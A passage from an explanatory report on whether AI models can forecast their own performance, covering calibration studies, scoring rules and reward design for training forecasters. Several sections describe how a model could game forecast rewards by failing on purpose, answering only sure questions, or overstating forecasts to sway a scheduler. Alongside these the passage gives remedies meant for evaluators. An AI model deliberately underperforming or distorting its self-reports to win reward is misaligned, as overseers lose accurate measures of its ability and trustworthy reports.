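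The result is less informative about capability because models tend to find the same subjects hard, which left little self-knowledge to test. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in capability was specific to a particular model. When models were shown the exact questions, their predictions of their own capability had a correlation of +0.43 with the results, compared with +0.40 when they were asked about AI agents in general. The average of other models' measured results had a correlation of +0.83. An evaluator who already has other models' results therefore has little reason to ask a model which subjects it will find hard.

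Larger models did not clearly describe themselves more accurately than smaller ones. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, frontier models' self-descriptions were only 0.02 more accurate, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17, which leaves room for a modest improvement. Where frontier models did predict themselves better, they also predicted other models better.

Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviours in the training data, but did not broadly improve at predicting others. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. An evaluator who trains a model this way needs to measure its behaviour again afterwards and grade its predictions against the new results.

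### What correlation leaves out

Correlation measures whether forecasts rise and fall with the results. The calculation subtracts the forecasts' and results' own averages and adjusts for their spread, so adding 30 points to every forecast or halving every forecast's distance from the average does not change the correlation.

Suppose a model scores 30, 50 and 70 on three subjects, and two forecasters had predicted the following.

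| Forecasts | Mean absolute error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 70, 80, 90 | 30 | 1.00 |
| 40, 35, 75 | 10 | 0.80 |

The first forecaster has a perfect correlation despite overestimating every score by at least 20 points. The second makes much smaller errors but puts two subjects in the wrong order. A third forecaster who said 50 each time would have a mean absolute error of 13. Its correlation would be undefined because its forecasts never vary, and Blandfort and Pawar would record it as zero.

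Correlation is still a reasonable choice for their question, which was whether models know how their own behaviour varies. They also reported signed errors, which reveal a bias that correlation misses. When models worked from a description alone, they understated their rates of harmful behaviour by an average of 19 percentage points. Asking about the model itself instead of AI agents in general lowered the predicted rates by 15 points, or by 9 points if the model saw the exact questions.

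When asked about themselves, models predicted less harmful behaviour and higher scores on the capability evaluation. The capability bias is in the same direction as the overconfidence that Barkan, Cole and their colleagues found in coding and engineering.

### An outside standard for benchmark scores

Park and colleagues provide a rough outside standard for judging self-forecasts. In their study, GPT-5 forecast older models' scores from benchmark descriptions and missed by about 15 points on average. Its average error was almost the same for results from 2023 and 2024 as for results from 2025.

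That consistency suggests that GPT-5 wasn't simply remembering published scores. To check further, the researchers collected 79 results from new papers that search engines had not yet indexed. GPT-5's predictions were again off by 15 points on average, compared with 25.5 for guessing the average score. In a small pilot study, seven doctoral students made 140 predictions from the same descriptions and were off by 19.6 points on average, more than GPT-5 was on the same questions.

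A mean absolute error gives more information about the exponential payoff than a signed average does. The payoff curve flattens as errors grow, so for a given mean absolute error, the average payoff is lowest when all the errors are the same size. At a tolerance of 10 points, GPT-5's average miss of 14.8 points therefore implies an average payoff of at least 0.23. The average payoff could be as high as 0.85 if GPT-5 were exactly right on most forecasts and off by 100 points on the rest. The mean absolute error also doesn't show whether GPT-5 usually guessed too high or too low.

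Park and colleagues examined GPT-5's 100 largest errors in predicting accuracy. In about a third, its prediction was too close to the score random guessing would produce. In another third, it underestimated how errors accumulate in multi-step tasks. A model that made the second mistake about itself would be overconfident particularly on long tasks.

The study also includes one self-forecast. Before the paper was available online, the researchers asked GPT-5, which had a search tool, to predict the average error on the paper's forecasting task. It predicted 16.0 points, and GPT-5's actual error was 14.7. The forecast was good, but one success is weak evidence of skill.

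GPT-5's forecasts of other models' scores were off by 15 points, while models' forecasts of the scores for their own finished work in OWE-Bench were off by at least 21 points. These errors can't be fairly compared, because the two sets of scores may not be equally hard to predict. A fair test would have an outside model read the same OWE-Bench logs and forecast the same scores.

### How well people forecast benchmark progress

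Human forecasts are another standard for judging AI self-forecasts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. The table covers the four benchmarks with percentage scores.

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7 | 88 | 80.9 |
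| Cybench (hacking) | 35 | 62 | 82 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5 | 60 | 72.6 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24 | 40 | 40.7 |

Across four benchmarks, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average, while predicting no change would have missed by 30. Early respondents saw older starting scores for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, from before OpenAI announced its o3 model. On a fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, which measures skill at machine-learning research and uses a different scale, the median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13.

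The largest miss was on Cybench, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI concludes from respondents' explanations that some expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. These respondents were partly forecasting what companies would report, so the miss doesn't only reflect a misjudgement of AI's abilities.

These figures describe the median of hundreds of people, and most individuals probably did worse because their errors partly cancel in the median. The survey also asked about the best score any AI system would reach, which one weak system hardly affects. A system forecasting its own performance, however, has to allow for its own failures.

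Some respondents also gave 80% intervals. On each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these intervals contained the result. The average was 81%, close to the intended 80% and far better than the 55% in OWE-Bench. But intervals were optional, and fewer than half of the respondents gave a valid one. Everyone was also forecasting the same five results, so one surprise would have made many intervals miss at once.

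### Skill at forecasting the world

By 2026, leading AI systems did about as well as top human forecasters on general questions about world events. The Metaculus comparison described earlier found no clear difference between them.

These studies don't establish that AI systems can forecast their own performance accurately. A model asked about a new task usually has no record of its own attempts at similar ones, whereas someone predicting an election can look up polls and past results. Even when Blandfort and Pawar supplied such a record, an outside model made better use of it than the model being forecast did. All fourteen models in OWE-Bench overestimated their own work, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, two of the strongest available.

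A direct test would have one system forecast world events, other models' results and its own results, then compare each set of forecasts with a suitable baseline. If the system beat the baseline on everything except its own results, the problem would be self-knowledge rather than forecasting in general.

### The measures side by side

| Study | Forecast | Measure | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|---|
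| Barkan and colleagues, coding tasks | Probability of success, before or during the work | Average overconfidence and AUROC | Opposite errors that cancel in the average and don't affect the ranking |
| Barkan and colleagues, contracts | Probability of success, with a decision to accept or decline | Profit | How far a forecast was from the model's threshold; whether caution made up for overconfidence |
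| Cole and colleagues | Median and 80% interval, after the work | Average overestimate and interval coverage | The size of individual misses; the width of the intervals |
| Blandfort and Pawar | Expected rate in each condition | Correlation, with signed errors reported separately | Uniform overestimation or underestimation, in the correlation |
| Park and colleagues | Single number for another model's score | Mean absolute error | The direction of the errors; whether a few large misses dominate |
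| Epoch AI | Median of many people's forecasts, with some 80% intervals | Distance from the result and interval coverage | The accuracy of individual forecasters, in the median |

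## When the model is rewarded for its forecasts

If an evaluator applies a scoring rule only after collecting the forecasts, and never tells the model about it, the rule can't affect the forecasts. An improper rule may then rank forecasters badly, but it won't lead them to exaggerate. Putting the formula in the prompt can change the model's answer if the model can work out which answer scores best and is trying to score well. Training can change the answer without either condition. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several responses, a formula gives each one a reward, and an update makes the better-rewarded responses more likely, so the model can learn to exploit a flaw in a formula it has never seen.

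### Proper rules as training rewards

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to forecast news events, rewarding each version with a different strictly proper scoring rule. The rules were the log, Brier and spherical scores, the Beta(8,8) score and a Beta(2,8) score, which puts most of its weight on low thresholds. Each version trained on the same 7,076 questions for 200 steps, with eight responses per question. The researchers then tested the versions on 965 new yes/no questions about politics, business, sport and similar subjects, whose answers the model could not influence.

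Under all five rules, an honest forecast has the best expected reward. But training compares a handful of responses at a time, and the rules differ in how much the rewards for those responses differ. If an event happens after one response gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 5%, their rewards differ by 1.61 under the log score and 0.08 under the Brier score. For responses of 50% and 60%, the differences are 0.18 and 0.09. Training on the log score therefore discourages forecasts that gave a very low probability to what happened much more strongly than training on the Brier score does.

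The table shows the test results. Calibration error here is an average, not a sum, with the forecasts sorted into ten bins.

| Training reward | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
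| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

All five rewards improved accuracy and calibration. A model that always forecast 28.5%, the share of test events that happened, would have had a Brier score of 0.204.

The differences between the trained versions are harder to interpret, because each row of the table comes from a single training run. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training three times each with different random seeds. The log-trained versions then had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), reversing the order in the table, and the same average AUROC. The scores of the three Brier-trained versions ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, about four times the difference between the two averages. Beta(8,8) may really be a worse reward, since its score of 0.1731 is worse than those of all six repeated runs. A likely reason is that most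 of the events didn't happen, so good forecasts were often low, and Beta(8,8) gives little weight to thresholds below 25%.

The kind of error differed more consistently than the amount. The researchers used a statistical model to split each version's performance into bias, noise and information about the outcome. Across the repeated runs, Brier training produced forecasts with more information than log training, but also more noise and bias. The extra noise would tend to cancel the benefit of the extra information, which fits the identical AUROCs. The rules therefore seem to have trained different forecasters, but there is little evidence that either the log or the Brier reward produces a more accurate one. The experiment covered one base model and one set of questions, and some versions used more computing power because they wrote much longer responses.

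### Paying for precision

A forecaster can be honest without being well informed. A model may sincerely believe it has a 50% chance of success when trying a few similar tasks first might have shown that the chance is 90%. Every strictly proper rule rewards the extra information, but some reward it more than others.

Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, study this with a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1. The forecaster can flip the coin as many times as it likes, with c deducted from its reward for each flip, and then states the probability that the next flip will land heads. To compare rules fairly, they rescale each one so that a forecaster who knows the coin's chance of landing heads earns 1 on average and a forecaster who never flips it earns 0.

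After n flips of a coin with bias p, one more flip raises the expected score by about

p(1 − p)·w(p)/(2n²),

where w is the weight that the rule gives to thresholds near p. The forecaster stops when this gain falls below c, which happens after about √(p(1 − p)·w(p)/(2c)) flips.

The rescaled Brier score has a constant weight of 24, and the rescaled log score has a weight of about 5.18/(p(1 − p)). If each flip lowers the reward by 0.0001, a forecaster rewarded with the Brier score flips a fair coin about 173 times, but a coin that lands heads 95% of the time only about 75 times. With the log score, it flips either coin about 161 times. The log score therefore rewards precision about nearly certain events much more than the Brier score does.

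Averaged over all coins, a forecaster's error is about 3% larger under the log score than under the best possible rule, compared with 10% larger under the Brier score and 17% larger under the spherical score. The order depends on how the evaluator measures error. The Brier score does slightly better than the log score if large errors matter far more than small ones, for instance if the evaluator averages the eighth power of the error. These results are exact only as the cost per flip approaches zero, but simulations by Neyman and colleagues gave a similar picture at higher costs.

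Larger rewards also reduce the average error, but with steeply diminishing returns. The error is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the reward's size, so halving the error takes rewards 16 times as large.

For a self-forecast, a trial attempt at a similar task corresponds to a coin flip in the theory. The theory applies only if those attempts carry a penalty, such as a deduction for computing time. Turtel and colleagues did not penalize longer reasoning, so their experiment doesn't test the theory.

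### When the forecaster controls the result

Proper scoring rules assume that the forecaster can't affect the outcome, but a model that forecasts its own result and then does the task can. If the model succeeds 70% of the time when it tries, its expected Brier penalty is 0.21 when it forecasts honestly and tries. If it forecasts 0% and then fails on purpose, its penalty is 0. The log score has the same defect, with penalties of 0.61 and 0.

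The exponential payoff can also reward a model for failing on purpose. Suppose a model's benchmark score varies around 64 with a standard deviation of 12 points, and the tolerance is also 12. An honest forecast of 64 has an expected payoff of 0.52. If the model instead forecasts 0 and leaves every answer blank, its payoff is 1.

The model can also get the full reward without failing completely. If it is certain of half the answers on the test, it can forecast a score of 50 and answer only those questions. This would be harder to notice than a score of zero because 50 looks like an ordinary result.

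A model in training could learn this behaviour without planning it. If one reward updates both the forecast and the work that follows, low forecasts that happen to be followed by weak attempts will score well, and training will make this combination more common.

### When the forecast itself changes the result

A forecast can also affect the outcome through other people's decisions. If a scheduler gives an agent more turns when its forecast is high, stating a higher probability makes success more likely. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) analyses such forecasts. It counts a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once it has made that forecast.

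Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time when it forecasts 70%, and each point it adds to its forecast raises its chance of success by 0.3 points. The honest forecast is 70%, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.210. If the agent forecasts 85% instead, its real chance rises to 74.5% and its expected penalty falls to 0.201. This is the lowest expected penalty it can get, so the Brier score rewards it for overstating its chance of success by 10.5 points.

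The agent exaggerates because the Brier penalty for misreporting grows with the square of the error, while the benefit of making the result more predictable grows in direct proportion to the exaggeration. For small exaggerations, the benefit is therefore always larger than the penalty. If the honest forecast were 30%, the same incentive would lead the agent to state 15%. For yes/no forecasts under the Brier score, the error can't exceed the strength of the influence multiplied by the distance between the stated forecast and 50%. Here that limit is 0.3 × 35 = 10.5 points, and the agent's error equals it.

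Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one honest forecast in which a different forecast scores better. When they draw the relationship between forecasts and outcomes at random, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it lies at the edge of the range, such as 0% or 100%.

For yes/no outcomes, an evaluator who knows a limit on how much the forecast can influence the outcome can partly fix this problem by choosing a scoring rule that makes the remaining error as small as desired. But the penalties for misreporting must then vary enormously across the probability scale. The rule used to prove this makes accuracy exponentially more important near 67% than near 50%, and every rule with the same guarantee provably has a similar imbalance. A model trained on such a rule might learn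 very little about probabilities in the range where the penalties are small.

With three or more possible outcomes, even this repair is impossible. Some error always remains, and when the influence is weak, the error is at least proportional to the influence. This limit applies to forecasts of benchmark scores, which can take many values.

Changing how the forecaster learns works better than changing the scoring rule. The agent above exaggerates because it gets credit for moving the result. A developer can remove that credit by recording the results that follow each round of forecasts and training the agent to match them in the next round. The forecasts in the example would then fall from 85% to 74.5%, then to about 71.4%, then to 70.4%, and settle at 70%.

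Accurate forecasts don't rule out deliberate failure. A model that forecasts a 0% chance of success and then fails on purpose has made a perfectly accurate forecast, which counts as honest under this definition.

### Taking the run out of the forecaster's hands

The most direct remedy is to use a forecaster that can't affect the run. One copy of the model attempts the tasks, and its reward depends only on how well it does them. A second copy, which hasn't seen the results, makes the forecasts. If the evaluator completes the runs and stores the results before asking for forecasts, the forecasts can't change them. Barkan and colleagues did something close to this in their test on Python tasks, where they collected forecasts and attempts separately.

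The copy of the model that forecasts and the copy that does the task need separate rewards as well as separate conversations. If a developer rewards both for accurate forecasts, the copy doing the task still gains by being predictable, and both copies may learn to expect failure. The copy doing the task also shouldn't see the forecast, nor should any scheduler that sets how many turns it gets.

This design has two drawbacks. Training changes the model, so stored results gradually become outdated and the developer has to collect new ones. The design also can't cover forecasts that an agent makes partway through its own work, when the same agent decides what to do next.

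### Paying more for success

Where separation isn't possible, the developer can add a bonus for completing the task. Suppose the total reward is b for a success minus the Brier penalty. A model with success probability s that forecasts honestly has an expected reward of

b·s − s(1 − s).

If the model fails on purpose, its chance of success, s, is 0 and so is the reward. If its chance of success when it tries is p, trying gives a higher reward than failing on purpose whenever b is greater than 1 − p. Aiming for a value in between is never best, because the formula curves upwards in s, so its maximum is at one end of the range. For the log score, the bonus has to exceed the expected log penalty divided by p.

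| Chance of success when trying | Smallest bonus, Brier | Smallest bonus, log |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 2.04 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 5.60 |

With the Brier score, a bonus of 1 is enough for every task on which the model has any chance of success. With the log score, no fixed bonus is enough for every task, because the required bonus grows without limit as the chance of success falls. This is a good reason to prefer a bounded rule in training. Under either rule, the bonus must be larger if attempting the task itself reduces the model's reward.

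Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested rewards of this form in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions that other language models had generated from news articles. Most answers were names of people or places. For each question, the model gave one answer and a probability q that it was right. Although the model couldn't influence the event, it chose its own answer, so it could have guaranteed itself a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong with 0% confidence.

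They compared three rewards:

- Accuracy only: 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- Confidence score: 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. This equals a bonus of 1 minus the Brier penalty.
- Combined: the accuracy reward plus the confidence score, which makes the bonus 2 and keeps the reward between −1 and 2.

Training on accuracy alone made the model badly overconfident. Its average confidence score was below zero, so it would have scored higher by stating 0% confidence every time. Training on the confidence score alone fixed this, but the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of its responses. Combining the two rewards reduced this to about 4%. The combined reward also gave the highest accuracy, with a confidence score at least as good, although this comparison used only 207 questions.

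Under the confidence score alone, guessing always had a positive expected reward, but often a very small one. An honest guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.01, compared with 0 for giving up. The combined reward raises this to 0.11. The incentive to state q honestly stays the same, because the added term doesn't depend on q. A model in training may not respond to a tiny advantage, so a developer should set the bonus well above the break-even level.

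Chandak and colleagues also found that the fully trained model was better calibrated on three benchmarks unrelated to forecasting, including a set of difficult science questions. On these benchmarks, the model judged whether its own answers were right. This is close to a self-forecast, although the model made the judgement after choosing an answer.

A bonus is less reliable when the result is a score instead of a success or failure. The model in the earlier example averages 64 points with honest work but can guarantee 50. If its reward is the exponential payoff plus b times its score as a fraction of 100, honest work beats a blank test when b is above 0.75. To beat a guaranteed 50, b has to exceed about 3.4, because honest work raises the average score by only 14 points. At that level, the forecast contributes only a minor part of the total reward.

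### Prizes for the best forecaster

A proper rule also stops encouraging honest forecasts if only the top forecaster is rewarded. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, by Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), gives an example with two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which it considers 20% likely. If it states 95% instead, its expected Brier score gets worse, but it wins if the event happens, which it considers 80% likely.

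Prizes for the closest forecast distort point forecasts too. Suppose three forecasters all think a benchmark score is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. If they all state the median, 50, each has a one in three chance of winning. If one of them states 49 instead, that forecaster will win almost half the time.

Real contestants do this. In 2017, Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning contests, ran one to predict US college basketball results. The winner later explained that he had modelled what his rivals would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

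Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed method of picking the winner can always make honesty strictly best. Their repair is a lottery. With n forecasters and a proper score between 0 and 1, where higher is better, each forecaster wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

A forecaster can't change the others' scores, so its best way to win is to raise its own expected score by forecasting honestly. In the example, the first forecaster expects to win 50.5% of the time if it states 80%, and 49.4% if it states 95%.

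Those figures also show that skill barely affects who wins the lottery. No forecaster's chance can exceed 2/n, so with 20 entrants even a perfect forecaster would win at most 10% of the time. A second version holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win, but this guarantee requires independent events, and tasks that share tools and graders aren't independent. Both versions need a bounded score, so neither can use the log score.

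Reinforcement learning can avoid the problem in a similar way. Turtel and colleagues subtracted the group's average reward from each response's reward, which leaves the incentive for honesty intact. They did not then divide by the spread of rewards in the group, a common next step, because doing so can distort that incentive. Reinforcing only the best-scoring response in each group would bring back the incentives of a prize.

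*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that a contestant who is far ahead can have an incentive to misstate its probabilities, however many questions there are. Organisers have often assumed that enough questions would keep contestants roughly honest. In the paper's example, one forecaster is 90% confident of each event's outcome, while its rivals know nothing and state 50%. If the leader honestly states 90%, it beats them on the Brier score only if more than 70% of the events go as it expects. If it states 70%, the threshold falls to 60%. Stating 70% worsens its average score but makes it less likely to lose its lead through bad luck.

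They also find conditions under which two contestants will be nearly honest. Each must be uncertain about the events and about the other's forecasts, and must think the contest is close, with its own chance of winning between roughly 20% and 80%. More questions then bring the forecasts closer to the contestants' real beliefs. But if one contestant is even slightly more skilled, enough questions will reveal it, and the contest will no longer be close.

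Monroe and colleagues expect exaggeration to return when there are more than two strong contestants, since each has to beat the best of the others. They suggest showing less information on leaderboards, so that contestants can't tell whether they are far ahead or behind. They also conjecture that with enough questions the best forecaster will usually win anyway. If that is right, a prize could identify the best forecaster, but an evaluator couldn't rely on the winning forecasts because they might be exaggerated.
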